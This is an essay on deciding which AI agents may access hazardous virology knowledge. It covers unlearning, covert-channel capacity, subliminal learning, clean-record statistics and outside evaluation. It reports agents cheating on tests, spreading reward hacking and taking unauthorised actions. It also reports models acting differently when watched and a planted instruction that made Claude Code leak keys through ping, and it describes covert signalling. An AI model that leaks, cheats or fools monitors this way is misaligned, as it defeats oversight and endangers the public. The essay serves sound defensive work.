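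Tracking across accounts has a privacy cost too, because the company has to keep and compare conversations from people who have done nothing wrong.

### Removal by the same measure

Removal limits leakage without tracking anyone. If an agent has no tools or documents, everything it can reveal beyond what the asker already knows comes from its weights, $\Theta$. However many answers people collect, and from however many accounts,

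$$I(Y; h) \le I(Y; \Theta),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. If removal left only two bits of information about the withheld answer in the weights, a thousand people pooling their answers could not extract more than two bits. A running account can't match this, because an attacker can always try to open another account.

Getting $I(Y; \Theta)$ that low is difficult. Barez and colleagues argue that a model which has unlearned a particular chemical synthesis or hacking technique may rebuild the ability from harmless knowledge it kept. They suggest that facts can be fairly localised, but abilities come from combining many facts, often from different fields. A model could therefore show no knowledge of any fact the developer removed and still be able to do what the developer feared. They want evaluations to check how the remaining knowledge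 might combine, but they argue for the concern without measuring how often this happens.

This argument is the aggregation problem applied to a model's own knowledge. If the retained facts $R$ together determine the withheld answer $Y$, then $H(Y \mid R) = 0$, and removing the answer removes no information in the strict sense. Removal may still make the answer much harder to derive. As with the encrypted message, an answer that follows from public facts in principle can be too hard to derive in practice, though less so as models get better at reasoning.

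Barez and colleagues also warn that removing knowledge can create blind spots in a model's own safeguards. A model without knowledge of a class of security flaws may fail to detect one. For the same reason, an agent without virology knowledge would be poorly equipped to detect that its individually harmless answers were adding up to something dangerous. A developer who filters the public agent would probably need a fully informed model to monitor it.

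Removal cannot keep a running total of what a user has learned, because the developer does it once, before anyone asks a question, and the filtered model handles each question the same way however many came before. Gating can keep one if every request passes through a system that stores histories and can link the user accounts involved. Information-flow control could also do so if its policy added up the size of each answer, but labels alone do not. A removable module does not record past requests, though the software that controls it could switch it off once a project had used up its allowance. None of these totals would include answers from a copy of the weights that someone runs privately.

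The institute's public agent has thousands of anonymous visitors, and it would be hard to track each one, so removing the hazardous knowledge suits it better. The biosecurity agent has a few named users who need the complete knowledge. The institute can track their histories, and a person can investigate an unusual pattern before deciding whether to cut anyone off.

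## Can a cleared agent pass knowledge on through covert channels?

Tracking users' questions doesn't stop an agent from passing on knowledge by itself. The institute's biosecurity agent reads restricted virology, but it also has to send outputs such as status messages and requests for computing time. If someone has hijacked the agent with planted instructions, or if it has harmful aims of its own, it could use these ordinary outputs to signal what it has read.

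Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) set out the classical version of this problem. A customer gives private data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that the program passes nothing to its owner. The customer can stop the program from writing files or sending messages, but the program can still leak data through the size of its bill, which the owner has to see. It can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, which another program running at the same time can detect. Unlike wrong results, a leak usually gives the customer no sign that anything is wrong.

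### How a covert channel differs from inference

A covert channel carries information through a path that nobody intended for communication. In a storage channel, one program changes something that another can read, such as the list of files in a shared folder. In a timing channel, one program changes how long something takes and another measures the delay. Lampson used "covert" more narrowly, for effects such as the load on the machine, and treated leaks through stored data and through the bill for using a program as separate kinds.

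An outsider can infer one person's donation from accurate group totals without the source's cooperation. A covert channel, by contrast, needs a sender that cooperates with the receiver, so the visible message can be about anything. A filter for virology content would pass a message saying that an analysis has finished, even if that message also carried hidden virology information.

According to Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, it makes little sense to look for covert channels in a system whose programs can release secrets through ordinary files and messages. The guide also excludes administrators from the analysis, who have easier ways to leak information. A dishonest member of the biosecurity team also has an easier way, which is to read the agent's answer and repeat it elsewhere.

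### Three bits at a time

A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry. Suppose the biosecurity agent may tell other staff that an analysis has finished, and can choose among eight equally acceptable wordings. One choice among eight carries at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, so over 200 messages the agent could send at most

$$200 \times \log_2 8 = 600 \text{ bits} = 75 \text{ bytes}.$$

That is about one line of plain text. The table shows how long the agent would need to leak various secrets at this rate if it sent one message a minute.

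| Secret | Size | Messages | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,024 candidates is correct | 10 bits | 4 | 4 minutes |
| Encryption key | 64 bits | 22 | 22 minutes |
| Random 12-character password | 79 bits | 27 | 27 minutes |
| Protocol of about 10,000 words, compressed to a quarter of its size | 120,000 bits | 40,000 | 28 days |
| The same protocol, uncompressed | 480,000 bits | 160,000 | 111 days |

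*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes systems that fail as soon as a small, fixed amount of information gets out from those that fail only if a channel keeps up a high enough rate. A slow channel is therefore a serious threat to a password and a much smaller one to a long protocol. But hazardous knowledge can also be short. If someone has a published method and lacks only one detail, a few bits could be enough to tell them which of the plausible options works.

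Measuring only the long-run rate can hide this danger. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a channel that takes 1 tick of a clock to send its first bit, 2 ticks for the second, 4 for the third, and so on. Its average rate over $n$ bits is

$$\frac{n}{1 + 2 + \dots + 2^{n-1}} = \frac{n}{2^n - 1},$$

which approaches zero as $n$ grows. By the standard definition its capacity is zero, yet it delivers a 4-bit message perfectly in 15 ticks. Moskowitz and Kang therefore recommend also considering how long the secret is, how quickly it could leak and how accurately it would arrive.

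### Why designers accepted small channels

The Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1985 standard for secure computers, included *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. The guideline classed a channel's bandwidth as high if it exceeded 100 bits per second. Many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and a system that could leak secrets as fast as a terminal displayed text could hardly be called secure. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings, but systems were supposed to be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits per second.

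Designers accepted small channels because programs that share a machine nearly always affect one another a little, and removing every such effect would slow the machine down for honest users. Gligor notes that no specific policy justified the figures of 0.1 and 1 bits per second, and argues that the limit should depend on the secret. In one example, a system holds 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and an audit would probably detect it. In another example, a 64-bit key is valid for an eight-hour session. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second would leak the key in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

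The institute's agent sends 3 bits a minute, or 0.05 bits per second. This is too slow for the Orange Book to call for an audit, but fast enough to leak the key in 22 minutes. The capacities of parallel channels add up, so 100 copies of the agent could together send 5 bits per second. Gligor recommends counting such combinations, although the Orange Book did not require it.

Hazardous knowledge also stays useful much longer than a session key. At 1 bit per second, which the Orange Book described as acceptable in most settings, the compressed protocol in the table would leak in about 33 hours. For an agent that runs for months, a limit on the total amount leaked is therefore more useful than a limit on the rate.

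### Narrowing the channels and paying for it

Lampson's remedy was masking, in which the customer determines everything the program puts into a channel. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from published prices. The operating system would have to enforce the customer's choices, if necessary by slowing the program down. Lampson expected this to take a lot of resources and suggested limiting a channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative.

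The institute could apply masking to status messages by giving them a fixed format. The agent would report a code, and ordinary software would turn it into a sentence. This would remove the choice among eight wordings, but the staff would also lose any explanation of what went wrong. The institute could remove some other free choices with almost no drawback. Gligor found that an operating system can assign identification numbers at random with negligible loss of speed, and the institute's software could choose file names in the same way.

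Fixed wording still leaves the agent free to choose when it sends a message. Moskowitz and Kang express the capacity of a simple noisy channel as

$$C = \max \frac{H(X) - H(X \mid Y)}{E(T)},$$

where $X$ is the signal sent, $Y$ is the signal received and $E(T)$ is the average time per signal. The numerator is the information that gets through, and the maximum is over how often the sender uses each signal. A defender can lower $C$ by adding noise, which raises $H(X \mid Y)$, or by adding delay, which raises $E(T)$.

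Adding noise to disrupt a covert channel can slow a system slightly or severely. Gligor reports that blurring the clock that programs can see slowed one VAX computer by only 5–6%. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database in which 15 users must all approve an update, and one of them might use their votes to send signals. Random refusals would blur the signal, but by Moskowitz and Kang's formula, an honest update would need nearly five attempts on average if each user refused 10% of the time, and about 28 if each refused 20% of the time.

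Delays are easier to manage when information mainly flows upward. If the staff agent sends a file to the biosecurity agent, it needs to know that the file has arrived, but the timing of the receipt could carry a signal back down. Moskowitz and Kang's "pump" is a device between the two that stores the file and sends the receipt itself, after a random delay based on how quickly the biosecurity agent has accepted recent files. If both sides work at about the same speed, the pump reduces performance only slightly.

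Separating the agents removes the resources they could signal through. The biosecurity agent could have its own machine, though this would leave some computing power idle. Lampson's confined programs also had to be memoryless, so that they could not keep data from one job and release it during another. An agent confined in this way would start each task without its long-term memory, so it would lose what it had learned about the team's work.

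When restricted information has to be released, a narrow declassifier can limit the amount. Costa and colleagues, for example, restrict a quarantined model to a yes or no. Numeric answers need a limited range. A whole number from 0 to 100 carries at most $\log_2 101 \approx 6.7$ bits, but a number stored with full precision can occupy 64 bits, enough for the encryption key. The timing of answers can also carry information, so the institute would need to release them on a fixed schedule and count them, since individually harmless answers can add up.

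All these measures depend on finding the channels first, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every one, even in a moderately complex system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a recent case in which Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, had a channel that was overlooked. The agent needed a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not for ping, which checks whether another computer responds. Instructions planted in a code file made the agent leak secret keys through the address lookup that ping performs. Audits can detect some uses of known channels, but Gligor warns that they often cannot tell a signal from ordinary activity, and that a sender can encrypt the content.

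### Training as a channel

An agent's outputs can also become training data for another model. The institute might want to train its staff agent on the biosecurity agent's past work, which contains many examples of expert reasoning. That work might state restricted knowledge openly. Even when the text looks unrelated to that knowledge, training on it can still transfer something.

This effect is called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else, then fine-tune a "student" from the same base model on the rest. The student sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal, even though it was fine-tuned only on numbers.

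Skills can transfer as well. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used 50,000 examples to teach a teacher model an arbitrary numerical function. They then trained a student model on the teacher's word lists and general answers, after filtering out digits and task-related words. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the function's results, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. The skill transferred only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A student trained on the teacher's written text explained none of the variation.

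Training on ordinary text strengthened a skill the student already had. Its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on 11,000 unrelated answers. The skill did not transfer to a model with a different base, which scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer work in which transfer between different models was possible when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. Transfer is most reliable between models that share a base, as all the institute's agents do.

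Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It disappeared when they updated all of the student's weights instead of training a LoRA adapter. Dubiński and colleagues also trained adapters, so their results don't contradict this. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% when there were none.

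None of these experiments tested whether a student could learn a hazardous fact, such as a step in a protocol, from unrelated text. The transfer also seems too imprecise for that. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers various preferences and found that, in 678 of 900 cases, a different preference increased more in the student than the teacher's own did. For example, a teacher that liked emerald could make its student favour green. A protocol with similar but wrong details would probably fail. However, Zhao and Zhong cite work by Behrens and Zdeborová in which a student acquired information about examples that its teacher had memorised but the student had never seen, so the transfer of facts cannot be ruled out.

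Deliberate signalling is a separate concern, because a large training set could carry a long message. Dubiński and colleagues used 250,000 word lists in the function experiment. If an agent could hide 3 bits in each list, the dataset would hold 750,000 hidden bits, more than the size of the uncompressed protocol in the table. It is unknown whether a student model could extract a message from such data during training, but a person who obtained the dataset might be able to.

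Reading the data is not enough to review it. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) write in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that a standard audit would miss the signal, though they found that the weight changes the data would cause can partly reveal it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports another defence: leaving out the few tokens on which teachers with different traits would disagree mostly removes the transfer. This defence requires knowing which traits to compare.

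The safest default is to restrict any model trained on restricted outputs, as the rule for combining labels implies. If the institute wants an exception, it should remove openly hazardous text, train on text instead of the teacher's probabilities, and preferably use a student with a different base model from the teacher's. It should also test the student on the withheld subject before and after training. These steps take time and give up some useful training data, but an unreviewed transfer could put the knowledge into the weights of an agent that anyone on the staff can use.

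### Nothing to signal

If the public agent's weights contain no restricted virology and it never reads any, it cannot leak that material through a covert channel, whatever the channel's bandwidth. This is the clearest advantage of removing knowledge rather than gating it, because the protection doesn't depend on finding every channel or on the agent's good behaviour. A removable module gives the same protection while it is off, provided the agent cannot turn it on.

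The biosecurity agent has to read restricted documents to do its job, so it could signal their contents even if hazardous knowledge had been filtered out of its weights. The institute would still have to confine that agent, but it could leave the public agent's covert channels open.

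## What evidence should justify moving an agent to a higher access tier?

Confinement limits what a cleared agent can leak, but someone still has to decide which agents to clear. Suppose the institute's staff agent has worked without trouble for six months, and the biologists want it to read the restricted virology that only the biosecurity agent can currently access. Granting that access would promote the staff agent to a higher tier.

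Moving an agent to a higher tier requires separate evidence that the people behind it are entitled to the knowledge, that their task needs it, and that this agent will handle it safely. The programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic check who customers are and what they plan to do, which covers entitlement and need. But a certified virologist with a genuine project can still have an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a preprint. Nor does a perfect record justify giving an agent exploit code if its job is to plan cell cultures.

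### Benefit against probability times harm

Let $b$ be the benefit of access per session, $p$ the extra probability per session that access leads to a serious failure, and $H$ the average harm such a failure does. Access is worth giving only if

$$b > pH, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < \frac{b}{H}.$$

Need and entitlement also affect the result. If the agent doesn't need the knowledge for its task, $b$ is about zero and no failure rate is low enough to justify access. If the users' intentions are doubtful, possible misuse raises $p$ even if the agent behaves well.

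Suppose access saves a scientist $100 worth of time per session. If a failure costs $10,000 on average, the institute can tolerate one failure in 100 sessions. If a failure costs $100 million, it can tolerate one in a million. Most leaks of hazardous knowledge would probably lead to nothing, but if one in 10,000 contributed to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the average would be $100 million. Nobody knows the real fraction even roughly, so this calculation can't give a precise threshold. But it shows that evidence good enough for an unpublished lab notebook can be thousands of times too weak for a pandemic pathogen.

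The benefit can change too. During an outbreak, a session might be worth far more than $100, which would justify accepting a higher failure rate for a few weeks.

### A clean record

The easiest evidence to collect is a record of sessions without a failure. If sessions are independent and each fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean sessions in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

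$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \ \Rightarrow\ p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean sessions, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. The table combines this bound with the decision rule, again assuming a benefit of $100 per session.

| Average harm per failure | Tolerable failure rate | Clean sessions needed |
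|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| $1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| $100 million | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| $10 billion | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

At 100 sessions a day, 3 million sessions would take 82 years.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) described the same limit for safety-critical software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Regulators wanted some aircraft systems to fail less than once in a billion hours, and a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also showed how little a clean record says about the future. Someone who starts with no view of the failure rate and then sees $n$ clean sessions should put the chance that the next $m$ are also clean at

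$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After 3,000 clean sessions, the chance that the next 3,000 will also be clean is only about one half. Good engineering practice and experience with similar systems add some confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found no way to show that they add enough to justify the confidence needed.

### Three thousand copies of one agent

Even the bound of 1 in 1,000 assumes that the sessions are independent, and sessions with copies of one model are not. If a planted instruction works on one copy, it will probably work on all of them. Suppose the 3,000 sessions cover 30 kinds of task, with 100 sessions of each. If every session of a given kind succeeded or failed together, the institute would have only 30 independent trials, and the bound would be 10%. For weaker dependence, survey statisticians use an effective sample size,

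$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is now the number of sessions of each kind and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. A correlation of only 0.1 reduces 3,000 sessions to about 275, which raises the bound to roughly 1 in 90.

Agents that share a workspace can also influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheats).

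A clean record also applies only to the conditions that produced it. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a code repository and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the cheat, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate in that setting is 1.5%. In Vaid's experiments, where agents saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Both results can be right, because the experiments used different models, tasks and rules for accepting work.

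The main weakness of the biologists' request is that the staff agent has never had restricted virology in its context, so it had no chance to leak any during its six clean months. An agent with harmful aims would also have good reason to behave while little was at stake. The institute could test the agent by planting harmless decoy documents marked as restricted and watching whether it moves them anywhere. Or it could give the agent real restricted documents for a trial period and have a person review everything it writes before any of it leaves the machine.

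### Tests by people who want the agent to fail

An attacker looks for the rare input that works, so ordinary sessions can't show how well an agent resists attack. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the AI security testing company Gray Swan publishes results of deliberate attacks on current models. The table gives three measures from the tracker for models released in November 2026. The first two measure how likely one jailbreak attempt is to get help with a chemical or biological weapon. The third is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task.

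| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

These are low rates for a single attempt, but attackers can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 2.9% chance each time would have an even chance of success after 24. Attackers also differ in skill. In Gray Swan's public competition in late November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a safeguard. Only 1,179 participants broke any, and they averaged 133 breaks each. The average rate across all participants is therefore a poor guide to what a capable attacker could do.

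An estimate of what an attack would cost is easier to use when deciding on access. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts.

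Gray Swan's cheating test is relevant to promotion because it measures whether an agent crosses a boundary without anyone asking it to. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test puts each agent through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The results are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 8%.

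Older models did worse in the British government's tests of hacking skill, where the rules forbade certain shortcuts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that rates of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. UK AISI, the government institute that ran the tests, treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes another British evaluation, reported in August 2026, in which agents took unauthorised actions online. An agent that breaks explicit rules in one run out of ten to finish a task is a poor candidate for a tier where safety depends on agents following rules, although none of this shows that an agent would leak a virology protocol.

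A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is a problem for all these tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the main limits of testing a finished model. Apollo, which looks for AI systems covertly working against their developers, has shown with OpenAI that models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation or oversight.

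The effect on the rule of three is easy to work out. Suppose a model recognises a fraction $a$ of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other $(1-a)n$ tests are informative, so the bound becomes

$$\frac{3}{(1-a)\,n}.$$

If the model recognises nine tests in ten, 3,000 clean results are still consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 100. Nobody can measure $a$ exactly, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down. The trial on real documents avoids fake-looking material, but an agent that behaves well only because a person is reviewing its work would pass it too.

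### Outside assessors

A developer that tests its own model has an interest in the result, and so does an institute that has already promised its biologists a better agent. In September 2026, leading AI companies promised outside evaluators employee-like access to their training, testing and deployment. Apollo argues that these people, whom supporters call embedded evaluators, can detect problems that a test just before release would miss. For example, a model might cause harm inside the company months before release, or the company's monitors might not cover every place where the model runs. Anthropic had such a gap in coverage on the contractor platforms where its filters were off for eleven months.

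OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect it in a model's reasoning. Transluce will spend six weeks on a narrower question that matters whenever an agent is promoted based on test results. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

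The value of this depends on what the assessors may see and publish. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of the employee-level access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but considers the partners credible and the planned investigations valuable. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that concern for trade secrets had led both Anthropic and OpenAI to seek significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Apollo, however, secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, a customer such as the institute could not tell whether a clean result meant that the assessors had looked for problems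 and found none, or that they had not been allowed to look.

An assessor's report about the base model also leaves out the institute's tools, memory and instructions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a format that could cover them, in which the developer makes specific safety claims and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify each one. The institute might claim that its agent never sends any part of a restricted protocol in its context to an address outside the team. An outside tester could then try to make the agent do so on the institute's actual system.

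### What exactly gets the clearance?

The most instructive recent assessment is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which covers variants that share the same saved version of the model but have different safeguards. OpenAI gave SecureBio, the organisation behind the BioTIER benchmark, access on 26 October 2026, three weeks before release. One test asked for help evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA.

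| Variant | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Full production safeguards | 100% |
| Biology classifiers off, early version | 2.1% |
| Biology classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| No biological safeguards of any kind | 0% |

Earlier OpenAI models had refused all such requests even with the classifiers off, because they had been trained to. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra almost never refused them. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one, then gave help that could also work for a harmful sequence. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied the corrected version on 6 November.

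A tester who had tried only the production version would have seen only perfect refusals. But SecureBio points out that a developer could disable the classifiers for users with trusted access. Moving an agent up a tier can therefore remove the safeguard that produced its good results in the tier below. At the least, evidence for a promotion has to come from the configuration the agent will run in afterwards.

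Configurations can also change after release without a change of name. The BioTIER paper had already found large shifts in a few models, and SecureBio now repeats the benchmark regularly. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7's refusal rate on hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month, so it answered about 34 more of the 398 prompts. Between 29 October and 5 November, the share of harmless prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while it still refused almost every hazardous one. SecureBio traced both changes to the filters around the models. An approval granted to "Grok 4.7" in early October would have covered noticeably weaker safeguards by November.

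These results support tying a clearance to an exact model and safeguard configuration, and letting it lapse when either changes. For an agent, the configuration should also include its instructions, its tools and the settings of any removable modules. This goes further than the tranquility rule, which restricts changes to an agent's label but not to the agent itself.

If companies adjust their filters every few weeks, a strict rule would leave the biosecurity team without an agent for much of the year, possibly during an outbreak. The change to Opus 5.5 helped honest users, but the agent would still have lost its clearance. Customers of a hosted model may also not know that anything has changed.

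The objection affects how much retesting each change should require, but retesting is still justified. The institute could run a fixed set of tests every night and after any announced update, and let the clearance continue if the results stay within set limits. According to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI already does something similar by checking new models against jailbreaks that worked on earlier ones. New weights, new tools or looser safeguards would require a full assessment. Memory is harder to handle because it changes with every session, and Vaid's results suggest that what an agent has seen can change how it behaves. Only making clearances expire at regular intervals deals with this gradual change.

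### How people get clearances

Governments have long made the same decision about people. In the United States, a person may see classified information only after they have been judged eligible, have signed a non-disclosure agreement and have been judged to need the information. An agent's access should also depend on both eligibility and need, so that a clearance for restricted virology doesn't let it browse every virology document.

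Screening for rare dangers is weak even when the test is fairly good. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (US National Research Council, 2003) gives the example of 10,000 employees who include ten spies. At a plausible level of accuracy, a lie detector that caught eight of the spies would also accuse 1,598 innocent people, so only about one in 200 of the accused would be a spy. Passing would be only modest evidence of loyalty, since it would lower the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,200.

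The same arithmetic would apply to a test for hidden aims in AI models, but a false alarm would do much less harm. Wrongly accusing an employee can end a career, whereas the institute can discard a suspicious agent configuration and try another. The institute can therefore set a stricter threshold than an employer could. It can also repeat a test thousands of times and keep a complete record of the agent's actions.

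In other respects, agents are harder to clear than people. Prison deters people but presumably not models. An update can replace an agent overnight, while a person changes little from one day to the next. A faulty configuration can also run as hundreds of copies at once, whereas a dishonest official is a single source of leaks. According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages in the July incident that ended with the attack on Hugging Face.

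US agencies used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years. They have been replacing this with continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal, financial and other records can prompt a review at any time. SecureBio's repeated testing does roughly the same for models. Because a model can change more in a week than most people do in five years, the case for continuous vetting is stronger for models than for people.

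### A sample ladder

The table illustrates how the institute might put these points together. The numbers are examples, not a standard that anyone has adopted.

| | Public agent | Staff agent | Biosecurity agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Public information | Internal virology | Restricted virology and computer security |
| People | Anyone | Named staff with an identity check | Named team with biosafety certificates |
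| Need | None required | A manager names the project | The team's head approves each project |
| Evidence about the agent | Jailbreak tests before launch | 3,000 clean sessions on varied work, with planted instructions and decoys among them | The same tests on the exact configuration, an outside assessment, and 500 clean sessions on real documents under full review |
| Expiry | Each new model version | Six months | 90 days, or the end of the project |
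| Loss of access | Restricted material in any answer | A confirmed leak or a failed retest | Any unexplained attempt to reach or send restricted material |

Under these rules, the staff agent would not move to the higher tier yet, because its record covers only internal material. The biologists may not need it to, since the institute can let them use the biosecurity agent, which is already cleared, if they hold the certificate and use it only for an approved project.

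Demotion should be quicker than promotion, because a single failure does more harm than a delay. One failure raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from about $3/n$ to $4.7/n$, so an agent with one failure needs about 4,700 sessions in total to reach the same bound as 3,000 sessions without a failure. If the institute fixes the fault by changing the agent, the count restarts from zero. The response can also be gradual. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, and the institute could similarly restrict an agent while it investigates. Notes that the agent saved in the higher tier should keep their labels, so that it can't open them after demotion.

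### Whether any evidence is enough for the top tier

A sceptic could accept this ladder and still object to its last column. The 500 reviewed sessions can't rule out a failure rate as high as 0.6%, but the decision rule requires a rate of one in a million when a failure does $100 million of harm on average. Outside assessors can't gather enough evidence in a few weeks or months to show a rate that low, and their evidence is weaker still if the model recognises tests.

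Clearing an agent adds a new route by which the knowledge could escape, so the benefit has to justify the added risk. A scientist on the biosecurity team already has much of the knowledge, and clearing that scientist adds little risk. The fact that governments clear people for their most dangerous secrets on statistics no better than these is therefore not enough to justify clearing an agent.

Access need not depend on the agent's good conduct alone. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and a reviewer checks everything it sends out and misses 1 leak in 100. The combined rate is 1 in 100,000, provided that the reviewer is no more likely to miss the agent's leaks than anyone else's. A deceptive agent would violate that assumption by choosing messages that reviewers miss. Fixed formats and limits on the total amount sent reduce the harm without relying on the reviewer, and engineers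 can check their effect.

The objection is therefore right about standing access, where a cleared agent reads and writes freely until someone raises a concern. No test available in 2026 could justify standing access to knowledge that might start a pandemic. The objection is less convincing for a short, confined task with a few permitted outputs, because a failure could release only a little of that knowledge. For the few protocols where releasing even a little would be too much, the tolerable failure rate is effectively zero, so the institute should not let any agent access them.
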